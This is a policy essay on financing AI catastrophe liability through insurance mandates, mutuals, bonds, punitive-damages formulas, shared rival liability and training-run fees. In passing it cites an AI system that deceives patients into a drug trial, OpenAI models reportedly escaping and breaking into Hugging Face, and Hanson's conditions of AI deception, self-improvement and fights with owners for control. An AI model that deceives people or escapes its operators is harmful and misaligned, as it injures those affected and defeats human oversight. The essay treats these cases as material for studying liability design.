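Fathom recommends that governments license private organisations to check AI systems against agreed safety standards. Connecticut will try this from July 2027 with up to five organisations, and courts will give their findings some weight as evidence. An insurance mandate could use the same organisations. If the insurer chose and paid them, the developer would no longer be hiring its own examiner, which would remove the conflict of interest that worries Weil.

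CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses but wait for better data before using it. Trout and colleagues sketch a version in which private insurers would cover about the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover losses into the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes similar layers but would make the private insurance mandatory.

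Waiting for data is sensible for everyday AI losses. For catastrophes, the wait could last until the first one happens.

### Two ways round a refusal

If the law requires $2 billion of cover and no insurer sells it, the frontier developers could insure each other through a mutual they own, which is the solution Trout prefers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that the members, with their own money at stake, would enforce safety standards, review each other's incidents and share the cost of safety research. It also argues that courts are too slow to do this work, and notes that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

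Suppose five developers each put $400 million into a mutual, giving it $2 billion, and one of them then causes a disaster that uses up the whole fund. The other four lose $1.6 billion between them, so each member has a financial reason to monitor the others. If each member paid a premium of $160 million a year, or 8% of a $2 billion limit, the mutual would take two and a half years to rebuild the fund. Until then, all five would lack the required cover unless they put in more money or the mutual had bought reinsurance.

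A mutual could also draw on knowledge that ordinary insurers lack. Trout suggests that developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do in similar programmes. Any surplus would go back to the members, so its premiums should be lower than a commercial insurer's. Trout and colleagues want traditional insurers and reinsurers to take part but don't expect them to provide most of the money.

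Competitors sometimes insure each other. Oxford Law Blogs gives the example of large US law firms, many of which belong to mutuals even though they compete for clients and could buy commercial insurance. It suggests that AI developers would have a similar reason to cooperate if the law made them share liability for a rival's catastrophe. The comparison is limited because an AI mutual might have only five members, all vulnerable to the same new method of attack, while a mutual for law firms can spread its risk over many members.

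If insurers refuse to offer cover, the other option is to make them supply it together, through what US law calls a joint underwriting association. If 100 insurers shared a $2 billion policy equally, each would risk at most $20 million. Trout expects this compulsory pool to charge much more than a mutual and spend less on preventing accidents. Governments could threaten to make developers buy from the pool if they failed to set up a mutual.

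An insurer's strongest way to influence a developer is to refuse cover, but a compulsory pool created to guarantee cover may not be allowed to refuse it. A mutual might avoid this problem. For a compulsory pool, lawmakers would need to limit the guarantee to developers that meet the pool's safety conditions. Otherwise, reckless developers could still deploy by paying the premium, and the insurers might pass part of the losses on to their other customers.

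In March 2026, four Chinese government agencies issued guidelines for expanding technology insurance, with AI among the priorities, and China's largest property insurer is state-controlled. This could increase cover quickly, but an insurer with orders to speed up AI adoption would find it hard to refuse cover for a dangerous model.

### Collusion and lenient owners

A mutual insurer would bring the main competitors in AI together to discuss which models are safe enough to release. These companies might use those discussions to keep safety standards low or to keep new entrants out.

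Trout recognises a version of the first danger. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what its industry normally does, so if one developer adopts a better test, rivals that don't use it may start losing lawsuits. An insurer that covers all of them would have to pay for those losses, so it might discourage the better test. It would want every developer it covers to meet the usual standard, but would have less reason to raise it. Strict liability mostly solves this, because the insurer pays for harm whether or not the developer followed industry practice.

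Strict liability would not stop the mutual's members from shutting out a newcomer. If the mutual is the only insurer that can meet the mandate, its refusal to cover a developer amounts to a ban. The members could also admit the newcomer but charge a premium it couldn't afford. Lawmakers could require the mutual to publish its conditions and let rejected developers appeal to a regulator. The regulator would then need to understand the technical reasons for a refusal, which is work that mandatory insurance was supposed to spare the government.

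The owners might also go easy on each other. In the example of five developers, the one that caused the disaster lost $400 million of the $2 billion paid out, whereas with a captive it would have lost the full $2 billion. A mutual therefore weakens each member's reason to be careful and relies on the other members to restrain it. They may do so when one developer is obviously reckless, but they are less likely to object to a risky practice that all five find profitable, such as shortening safety tests to keep up with competitors. An engineer on loan from one developer may also hesitate to fail a model made by a company that might later hire them.

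Trout replies that mutuals have a better record of preventing losses than investor-owned insurers, partly because members know each other's business and put pressure on careless ones. How well that record would carry over to AI has to be judged from evidence in other industries. Either way, a mutual could reduce the problem by giving outside directors a majority of the votes and by having independent reinsurers take a large enough share of each loss to insist on their own inspections. It could also raise premiums steeply for a member that failed an inspection, though this would work only if the other members were willing to fail that member.

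### Halting deployment for want of cover

Weil doesn't mind if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford insurance. Trout calls it a pyrrhic victory if AI development stops completely because nobody will sell coverage. These positions are compatible, since Weil has in mind a developer whose own practices make it expensive to insure, while Trout is worried about insurers refusing to cover anyone, which would stop even the most careful developer.

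Such a general refusal is most likely just after a disaster. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers suddenly excluded terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bank loans often required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy, which grounded commercial flights and halted large construction projects until the federal government intervened. Under an AI mandate, one developer's catastrophe might likewise frighten insurers into leaving the market, and every other developer would then be breaking the law if it kept its models running.

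A pause after a catastrophe might be a good idea, depending on whether the other models are dangerous, but insurers might leave simply because they had run out of capital. A law could let developers continue under temporary government cover while a regulator checked whether their models shared the flaw. The price would have to be high enough that developers didn't come to prefer the government's cover to private insurance.

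Lawmakers could also phase in the mandate, requiring $300 million or $500 million of coverage in the first year, which some insurers seem willing to sell, and $2 billion once a mutual or pool was ready. Developers could then delay setting up the mutual to put off the higher requirement, but a fixed date for the compulsory pool would make delay less attractive.

### Private rules in place of public ones

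If insurers wrote good safety rules for AI, governments might see less need to develop their own expertise. Trout considers this a reasonable worry but argues that private and public rules often support each other. Companies take private rules more seriously when they expect the government to step in if those rules fail. Insurers have also tested safety measures and then lobbied to make them compulsory, as they did with airbags.

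Insurers could lobby for weaker laws too, because anything that limits their customers' liability also reduces the claims they pay. Trout gives three reasons to doubt that this would have much effect. Lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. That evidence comes from an industry with many insurers and many kinds of customer. A mutual owned by a few AI companies would have much narrower interests, and Anthropic and OpenAI already try to influence AI legislation themselves.

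The government would still have to deal with extreme catastrophes, which premiums are unlikely to reflect. Weil wants to keep public oversight of these risks, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold insurers liable for false ones. Regulators could learn from the assessments which developers had trouble getting cover and why, and use this to write rules for the risks that premiums leave out.

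## Bonds that set money aside before deployment

A bond requires someone to put up or guarantee money before the developer deploys its model, whereas an insurer promises to pay after a disaster. The word "bond" covers two very different arrangements: deposits and surety bonds, which put the developer's own money at risk, and catastrophe bonds, which put outside investors' money at risk.

### Who loses the money

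To make a deposit, a developer puts cash or government securities into an account it can't touch. With a surety bond, it pays a surety company a fee to guarantee the debt. If the developer fails to pay, the surety pays and then tries to recover the money from the developer.

US coal companies use both to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. State and federal agencies held about $10.2 billion in such guarantees in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). The total includes "self-bonds", which are backed only by the mining company's own finances. GAO found that regulators had trouble judging whether companies were financially healthy enough to qualify, and getting other guarantees from those that no longer qualified. It recommended that Congress abolish self-bonds, but Congress had not done so by February 2026. A self-bond from an AI start-up would be worth least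 just after a disaster, when victims needed the money.

In 1990, the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a more ambitious deposit called an environmental assurance bond. Before starting a risky project, a company would deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage the project might do. It would get the money back, with interest, as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. The company would therefore have to prove that its project was safe, and would have a reason to pay for research that might help.

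The table shows how each type of bond affects how much care the developer from the worked example takes. The developer has $20 billion of assets, and its liability is capped at $20 billion. The coupon is the developer's yearly payment to investors in a catastrophe bond. The table excludes the surety's fee.

| Arrangement for $20 billion | What a disaster costs the developer | Safety spending per year | Yearly risk of disaster |
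|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | $20 billion | $69 million | 0.25% |
| Surety bond | $20 billion, which it must repay to the surety | $69 million | 0.25% |
| Catastrophe bond with a fixed coupon | Nothing | $0 | 1% |
| Catastrophe bond with a coupon equal to the expected loss | Nothing | $69 million | 0.25% |
| Catastrophe bond with a coupon of five times the expected loss | Nothing | $150 million | 0.05% |

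In the last row, the developer saves five dollars in coupon payments for each dollar it cuts from the expected loss, so it takes as much care as if it could lose the full $100 billion. Expensive bonds can therefore improve safety, but unlike a deposit, they do so only if investors can see the developer's precautions and judge how well they work.

The deposit stops this developer from spending the $20 billion on chips before victims need it. It doesn't make the developer more careful, since the developer could already lose the same amount in a lawsuit.

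### The AI catastrophe bond, step by step

Reti and Weil published the most detailed proposal for an AI catastrophe bond in AI Frontiers in January 2026. In their proposal, the developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate entity that holds investors' money as collateral. If the disaster defined in the bond happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to fund compensation. Otherwise, investors get their money back when the bond ends.

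The contract has to define the disaster, and Reti and Weil consider three types of trigger:

- A court trigger releases the money when a court awards damages. It is accurate but slow, and investors may wait years to learn whether they have lost their money.
- A parametric trigger depends on something measurable, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. It pays quickly, but the event may be a poor guide to the harm.
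- An index trigger depends on total losses from AI across the industry. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but a careful developer's bond can pay out because of a careless rival.

They suggest combining them. A technical failure could move the money into escrow, and a court could later decide whether to release it.

The coupon has a base rate and a surcharge that depends on the developer's safety practices. An independent body would score each developer on a Catastrophic Risk Index, much as agencies rate a company's debt, and safer developers would pay less. Reti and Weil think the index could draw on tests from organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits, because investors could not otherwise judge the risk.

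Catastrophe bonds have only recently begun to reward prevention. In February 2025, a North Carolina insurance association priced a $600 million bond that encouraged measures taken before a disaster to reduce damage. According to *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025), it was the first such bond after several failed attempts.

### What investors would charge

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They multiply this by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6, then add the 2% again:

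$$2\% + (4\text{ to }6)\times 2\% = 10\%\text{ to }14\%$$

The estimate of $350 million to $500 million in collateral assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The total of $50 million supports about $357 million of collateral at a coupon of 14%, and $500 million at 10%.

The market defines the multiple differently. The trade publication Artemis divides the *spread*, what investors earn for taking the disaster risk, by the expected loss (Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year*). By this definition, Reti and Weil's coupon has a multiple of 5 to 7. A multiple of 4 to 6 on the same basis would mean a coupon of 8% to 12%, and $50 million would then support about $420 million to $625 million.

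Investors normally also receive the interest on the collateral, which was 3.81% at the end of August 2026 (Artemis, 2026). An AI bond on Reti and Weil's terms would therefore pay investors roughly 14% to 18% in total. The table compares the price of this bond with the prices of existing ones.

| Bond | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catastrophe bond market, August 2026 | 2.50% | 5.05% | 2.0 |
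| Beazley's cyber bonds, 2024 | 1.15% | 12.25% | 10.7 |
| Beazley's latest cyber bond | 1.39% | 8.83% | 6.8 |
| Proposed AI bond | 2% | 10–14% | 5–7 |

Artemis calculated the figures for Beazley, a London insurer, by averaging across several bonds or parts of a bond. One part of the latest bond had an expected loss of 2.05%, close to Reti and Weil's assumption, and Artemis reports a spread of 10.5%, or 5.1 times the expected loss. Wildfire bonds sold at six to eight times the estimated risk in 2025, compared with two to four times for US windstorm bonds, because investors trust the wildfire models less (Claims Journal's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose 'Once Untouchable' Status*, 2025).

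So Reti and Weil's price is realistic for a danger that investors have seen before. The first AI bond might cost more, as the first cyber bonds did. At 10.7 times the expected loss, the coupon would be about 21%, and $50 million in coupon payments would support only about $234 million of bonds. That may be too pessimistic, because the 2024 cyber bonds had a lower expected loss, and bonds with lower expected losses often have higher multiples. The rating agency AM Best thinks the later fall in cyber prices may be due more to insurers sharing information about their policies and models than to investors getting used to the risk (Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*). AI developers could share information too, if they were willing.

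Raising $500 million shouldn't be difficult if the return is high enough. Investors bought more than $11.3 billion of catastrophe bonds in the second quarter of 2026 (Artemis, 2026). But $500 million would cover only 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster. Reti and Weil call their estimate a minimum and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

### What a better safety score is worth

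Suppose one developer's share of the collateral is $100 million. It pays 14%, or $14 million a year, with the worst score on the index, and $10 million with the best. Becoming safer can therefore save it at most $4 million a year, less than two hours of Anthropic's reported revenue in early 2026. Reti and Weil say frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance.

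A $4 million saving might persuade a developer to document its tests better or let in an auditor. It wouldn't cover the $150 million of precautions in the worked example, which reduce expected harm by $950 million a year. To cover that cost through a four-point difference in the coupon, the developer would need a $3.75 billion bond, about the size Reti and Weil hope the whole market will reach.

The index could still influence developers in other ways. Customers and regulators would see a bad score, and if the law required a bond before deployment, investors could block a model by refusing to buy the bond. Reti and Weil argue that a lack of buyers would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors also avoid bonds with vague triggers or untested models, so a regulator would need to find out why they had refused before treating their refusal as a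 warning.

### A model of the price

A related proposal, the AI risk bond, targets the unpredictable behaviour of current AI systems rather than extreme catastrophes. In its formal model of how investors would price the bond, an investor can put a dollar into a safe asset that returns *r*, or into the bond, which returns *R* if the trigger is not met and zero if it is.

The model treats the AI system's effect on the world as a random number, positive for benefits and negative for harm. Investors believe that this number follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with mean *μ* and spread *s*. The bond pays victims if the effect is at or below a negative threshold *τ*. Investors therefore put the probability of losing their money at

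$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\mu-\tau)/s}}$$

In equilibrium, the bond and the safe asset must be equally attractive:

$$(1-\pi)\left(1-e^{-aR}\right) = 1-e^{-ar}$$

Here *a* measures how much investors dislike risk. If *a* is 1 and the safe asset returns 4%, investors will demand a return of about 7.8% when they see a 2% chance of losing everything, and about 11.9% when they see a 4% chance. If that chance, *π*, reaches *e*⁻ᵃʳ, the bond can't be sold at any return.

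In the model, the required return falls as *μ* rises, so a developer pays less if investors expect its system to do more good. The return also falls as *s* falls, provided that *μ* is above *τ*. A developer can therefore lower its costs by making its system more predictable to investors, as long as they don't expect a disaster on average.

Both propositions are about what investors believe, and the model uses no data on losses. A developer that convinces investors that an unsafe system is safe pays as little as one whose system is safe. The second proposition also assumes that disclosure makes investors more certain without changing the average effect they expect. Publishing alarming test results would lower *μ*, which could raise the developer's costs.

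The proposal relies on auditors to check how developers manage risk, since auditors couldn't predict what a developer's system will do. A neutral body could assign the auditors in rotation to limit conflicts of interest.

The AI risk bond also lets each developer write its own trigger, on the theory that investors will demand a higher return if the trigger is weak. The model implies the opposite for a trigger that is too narrow. If a developer lowers *τ* so that only an enormous disaster counts, investors are less likely to lose their money and accept a lower return. Investors therefore have no reason to object to a bond that never pays victims. A regulator should write the trigger, or at least set the minimum it must cover.

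### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on requiring guarantees in advance comes from Texas oil and gas. A 2001 law made drillers buy cover for environmental damage they might be unable to pay for. The required bond is small, at $25,000 for an operator with up to 10 wells, $50,000 for one with 11 to 99, and $250,000 for one with 100 or more, according to the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2026). Insurers base the price on a driller's finances and safety record (American Economic Association's *Risky business*, 2019).

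Companies had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licence, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months and companies couldn't change them, so the economist Judson Boomhower could study the effects by comparing companies that already had a bond with similar ones that didn't yet need one. The results below come from his *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

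The share of companies that left the industry rose by about five to seven percentage points that year, from around 10%. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left, up from 17% the year before. The rate among the largest fifth barely changed, at 7%. Small companies also sold leases and cut their output by about 5%. Boomhower reports that larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

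The number of wells that departing companies abandoned without plugging fell from about 16 a month to about three. Relative to the number of leases, abandoned wells fell by 65% and violations of water protection rules by about 25%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes out of control, fell by 69%. Large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully, according to the American Economic Association.

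Some of the drop in blowouts may have had other causes. Compared with neighbouring Louisiana, which didn't change its rules, blowouts in Texas fell by 51%, with a margin of error from roughly 5% to 97%. Boomhower also couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so it's unclear whether the small drillers caused the drop.

This uncertainty matters for AI because blowouts are the closest parallel to an AI disaster. A driller knows when it is about to abandon a well, so it weighs the cost of plugging it against the near-certain loss of its bond. By contrast, an AI developer with a 0.05% yearly chance of disaster would expect to lose only $1 million a year from a $2 billion deposit. Insurers could also look up a driller's past violations, but AI developers have no record of past catastrophes to check.

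The study supports requiring a guarantee even when it can't cover the full harm. Boomhower puts the damage from one abandoned well at roughly $120,000, nearly five times the smallest bond. The bond requirement's effect was concentrated among companies that could most easily have escaped their debts through bankruptcy, so a similar rule for AI would probably change the behaviour of start-ups more than that of Alphabet or Microsoft.

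### Deposits that are too small or end too soon

Regulators often set bonds too low even when they know roughly what the damage will cost. Plugging a well on US federal land and restoring the site costs an average of $71,000. In 2023, the Bureau of Land Management held bonds averaging $3,873 per well, or about 5% of that cost, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). The minimum amounts dated from 1951 and 1960, and nobody had adjusted them for inflation. Officials could have asked for more, but 82% of bonds were at the minimum.

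The government raised the minimum bond in 2024, from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state. In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management (2026) proposed restoring the old amounts. It argued that high bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling, and that officials can still demand more from risky operators. The second argument is weak because officials rarely demanded more before. Coal mining bonds also fall short of cleanup costs. Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, estimates that restoring mines in seven eastern states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, while the available bonds total about $3.8 billion.

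A fixed bond amount would go out of date much faster for AI than for oil wells, because AI models change every few months. A law could make the amount rise automatically unless the regulator gave reasons for keeping it down, so that those who want a smaller bond would at least have to justify it.

A company can also escape its obligations by selling the source of the danger. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026) that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be transferred to companies with lower revenue. Wells that changed hands produced about as much as others afterwards, but their owners were less likely to plug them. An AI developer could similarly sell an old model to a company with few assets and ask for its deposit back. To prevent this, the regulator could keep the seller's deposit until the buyer had posted one of the same size.

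Deciding when to return the deposit is also harder for an AI developer than for a driller. A driller gets its bond back once it has plugged the well and restored the land. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, and the regulator could return the deposit after a few years without claims. But if the developer has published the weights, it can never show that the danger is over. Under Costanza and Perrings's rule, it might never get all of its money back. This would discourage developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models, but also penalise those that publish harmless ones, unless the regulator set their deposits close to zero.

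### Disputed triggers and falling shares

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how much the choice of trigger matters. A parametric trigger based on unauthorised access might have released the whole bond, even if the damage was modest. Under a court trigger, the bond would have paid nothing until a lawsuit ended, and under an index trigger it would probably never have paid.

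Investors would have good reason to dispute a parametric trigger, because they could lose everything they invested if one measurement crossed a threshold. The developer, which usually holds the logs that would settle the dispute, might want the bond to pay its victims or might prefer to hide the incident. The contract should therefore give an independent body direct access to the logs and the final say on whether the event occurred. Reti and Weil's escrow would also help, since a false alarm would only freeze the investors' money temporarily.

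AI bonds also do less to spread investors' risks than ordinary catastrophe bonds. Investors buy hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market as a whole. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also cause AI shares to fall. Suppose a pension fund has $10 million in AI bonds and $100 million in AI shares. If a disaster wipes out the bonds and cuts the shares by 30%, the fund loses $40 million at once. It would therefore want a higher coupon than on a hurricane bond with the same expected loss.

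Reti and Weil reply that some investors could buy the bonds while betting against technology shares. The bet would pay off in the same disaster that wiped out their bonds. But this hedge loses money when AI shares rise, and investors would pass that cost on to the developer by demanding a higher coupon.

If the collateral is in government securities, victims are better protected from a market crash than investors are, because the money would still be there after the developer's shares had collapsed. For the same reason, a regulator shouldn't accept AI companies' shares as collateral.

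### Who can afford to set money aside

Small companies find bonds harder to get. In 2003, supporters of a bill to relax the Texas rules argued that many small producers couldn't buy a bond at a reasonable price (Texas House Research Organization). A surety has to investigate each customer. The cost of doing so can push the bond's price well above the expected loss and exclude some companies that would have operated safely and profitably.

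Deposits give large developers a different advantage. Suppose the law requires $2 billion and a deposit earns 3.8% a year in safe securities. An established company that could earn 10% elsewhere gives up about $124 million a year. A start-up whose investors expect 30% gives up about $524 million. A catastrophe bond with a 12% coupon would cost either company $240 million a year. If the law allowed both options, the established company would choose the deposit and the start-up would choose the bond.

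The start-up would then have none of its own money in the fund, although companies like it are the most likely to escape their debts through bankruptcy. Lawmakers could require every developer to deposit a tenth of the amount from its own money and let it cover the rest with a catastrophe bond. The start-up's yearly cost would rise from $240 million to about $268 million, and it would lose $200 million of its own money if the bond's trigger were met.

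## Charges, shared liability and permits for harm no developer could pay for

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US regulators value a human life at roughly $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths. At the same value per life, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, and neither a developer nor its insurers could pay more than a small fraction of that. A large enough disaster might also stop the courts from working, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim.

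Four proposals are meant to charge developers for some of this risk anyway. Courts could award extra damages after a smaller accident, rivals could pay what the responsible developer can't, the government could charge a fee before each training run, or a regulator could ration risk through tradable permits.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would pay for their injuries, but Weil would add punitive damages because the developer could not have been sure, when it released the system, that its misbehaviour would do no worse harm than this. A more capable system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more harm.

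A post by Weil, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that one victim receives:

$$S = N\times\frac{C_P}{C_T}\times\frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it at the time of training or release. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victim's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total harm the developer should have expected from incidents small enough to pay for. The last fraction measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of this injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 0.2. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of this measure across all incidents small enough to pay for.

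Suppose a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, so *N* is $1 billion. It also has a 10% chance of deceiving 50 patients, causing each $1 million of injuries, so *C<sub>T</sub>* is $5 million. If the deception happens, each patient receives $200 million in punitive damages and the developer pays $10 billion in total. The developer has a 10% chance of paying this, so its expected cost is $1 billion, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

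The result depends on using expected harm for *C<sub>T</sub>*. Weil's post also suggests estimating *C<sub>T</sub>* from the harm the system has actually done, which would be $50 million here. The punitive damages would then total $1 billion, and the developer's expected cost would be $100 million, a tenth of what it should be.

A developer gains little under this formula by making only small accidents less likely. If it halves the chance of deceiving patients but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, *C<sub>T</sub>* halves and each award doubles. But if it eliminates small accidents, nobody can sue. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might eliminate these accidents, which serve as warning signs, without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk. In response, Weil proposes giving heavy weight to how closely each injury is related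 to that risk, but a court can apply that weight only if someone has been injured.

The award also has to be small enough to collect. In the example, near misses are 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, and the $10 billion award is about the most that insurers would cover. If near misses were only ten times as likely, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that punitive damages would then probably fail to deter the most extreme risks, and that governments might need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

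Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. Courts would start by assuming that only fairly small disasters are insurable, and a developer could prove otherwise by buying a bigger policy. If the developer had $100 billion of cover, only the risk of larger disasters would count towards *N*.

### Whether courts could do the sums

A jury would have to choose *N* after hearing rival experts. It would know more than a regulator could before release, because it would have seen how the system failed. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, a jury could have examined what OpenAI's escaped models did, but it would still have had to guess what else they might have done.

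Weil thinks large errors in jury awards are tolerable as long as they aren't biased in one direction. But the errors cancel out only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $20 billion. A developer that can pay only $10 billion would then pay $5 billion on average, half the right amount.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to Weil's plan:

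- It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process.
- Accidents that are closely related to uninsurable risks may be hard to find.
- Courts would estimate the relationship inconsistently and without all the available information.
- Developers would get such a noisy signal that they might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety.

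The due process objection is strong if judges try to make this change on their own. US courts limit the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages, and the ratio in the example is 200 to 1. Courts also generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which is harder to prove than negligence, and Weil doesn't expect judges to drop this requirement. The law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt the idea. A state legislature could remove the requirement, however, and Weil thinks a clear statute might also satisfy the Supreme Court, because developers would know in advance what they could owe.

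Legislation wouldn't solve the problem of noise. In the example, a legal team that could halve the award would save the developer an expected $500 million, the same amount it would save by halving the risk of catastrophe. If the lawyers cost less than the safety measures, the developer would hire them first.

A fixed formula would leave lawyers less to argue about. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one in *Foom Liability*, a blog post about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves and escape control:

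$$D = (M+H)\times F^{k}$$

*D* is the total damages and *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose *M* and *F* in advance. The exponent *k* is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm, such as intentional deception, self-improvement or a fight with the owners for control. If *M* is $10 million, *F* is 3 and the victims lose $50 million, the developer owes $1.6 billion when three conditions are met and $4.9 billion when four are. Under Hanson's proposal, much of the extra money would go to a wider group than the victims.

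Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, since it gives every condition equal weight and many of them are matters of degree. A court may find that a system was "sort of" self-improving. In the example, this finding could triple the damages, so lawyers would still have reason to dispute it.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that other frontier developers pay the damages that a liable developer cannot. The proposal is modeled on the guaranty funds that US states run for insurance, in which the remaining insurers pay the customers of one that has failed. After a court finds a developer liable, that developer would pay until its money runs out. Its rivals would then divide the remaining damages according to how risky each one is, estimated from computing power, AI revenue and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

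Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes a $100 billion disaster, and three rivals owe the remaining $80 billion. The last column of the table shows what the rivals would owe if developer A had halved its risk score before the disaster.

| Rival | Risk score | Amount owed | Amount owed if A halves its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $32 billion | $20 billion |
| B | 35 | $28 billion | $35 billion |
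| C | 25 | $20 billion | $25 billion |

Friedman argues that developers would try to become safer to reduce their share. But if the formula counts only computing power, parameters and revenue, A can't halve its score through better safety work and would have to shrink instead. A large, careful developer would pay more than a small, reckless one, so the formula needs to include a more direct measure of safety, such as outside test results.

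The more promising effect of shared liability is that it gives developers a reason to make their rivals safer. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion of assets spends $69 million a year on safety and has a 0.25% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Spending another $81 million a year would cut that chance to 0.05% and save its three rivals $160 million a year in expected payments, so the rivals would gain even if they paid for the extra safety work themselves. Friedman suggests rivals might agree on common safety practices, allow outside audits and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour.

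However, no single rival has enough reason to pay the $81 million cost alone, since A would save $64 million, B $56 million and C $40 million. Each would prefer the others to pay. They could agree to split the cost, but the risky developer might still refuse to let competitors inspect its models. A law could give competitors the right to inspect them through an independent auditor, who would not pass on trade secrets.

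Friedman proposes an antitrust exemption for safety agreements. Competitors could abuse this exemption, as they could an industry mutual, to agree on weak standards or keep out newcomers. A newcomer would also share liability for every existing developer's mistakes, which could discourage it from entering the market even if its own models were safe.

Shared liability need not make the developer responsible for the harm less careful. If it has to spend all its own money before its rivals pay anything, it has as much to lose as it does now. Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough and let less scrupulous buyers acquire its staff and technology, so the law might make rivals pay earlier. In the worked example, if rivals started paying after the first $10 billion, the responsible developer would cut its safety spending from $69 million to $35 million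 and its risk would double to 0.5%. Friedman would limit this problem by treating the rivals' payments as loans or by denying the responsible developer government grants.

A harder problem is that one reckless developer could bankrupt several careful ones. If C has only $10 billion, it can't pay its $20 billion share, so A and B have to pay more. Retrospective premiums in the nuclear industry avoid this because the law caps what each reactor owner owes. AI law could do the same, but that would leave less money for victims.

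Trout and colleagues also support spreading residual liability across the industry, which they think would formalise frontier developers' shared reputation. But shared liability only raises the limit on what developers can pay. It might cover most of a $100 billion disaster, very little of a $10 trillion one, and nothing after extinction. Like insurance, it also does little unless courts first hold a developer liable.

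### A fee before each training run

Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain size, before any harm occurs, and that the government act as insurer of last resort. For extinction risk, the fee is simply a tax, because the government could not compensate anyone after extinction either.

A government agency would first estimate how bad various disasters would be. Every year, it would ask experts, including the developers, how likely a model of a given size is to cause each one. It would then publish the coming year's scale of fees, based on "effective compute", the number of computing operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the experts put the chance of a disaster that kills a million people at one in 10,000, the developer would pay $1 billion.

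Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators for depending only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen a design. A fee based only on effective compute has the same flaw. Trout also mentions individualised fees, which could reward care, but the experts would then have to judge each developer's precautions, which outsiders may know little about.

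Weil makes a related objection to taxes on AI. A carbon tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, which isn't true of a unit of computing power. Weil adds that if regulators could measure the risk accurately before release, they could simply decide which models to allow.

The value the agency places on extinction could easily outweigh everything else. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so each one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%. Even if 10,000 training runs shared that risk equally, the fee for each would be $400 billion, almost three times all the money Anthropic has raised. The same sum would go into *N* in Weil's formula. The agency would have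 to either stop frontier training or choose a much lower value for extinction, and it could not settle that choice with a survey.

### Paying experts to be honest

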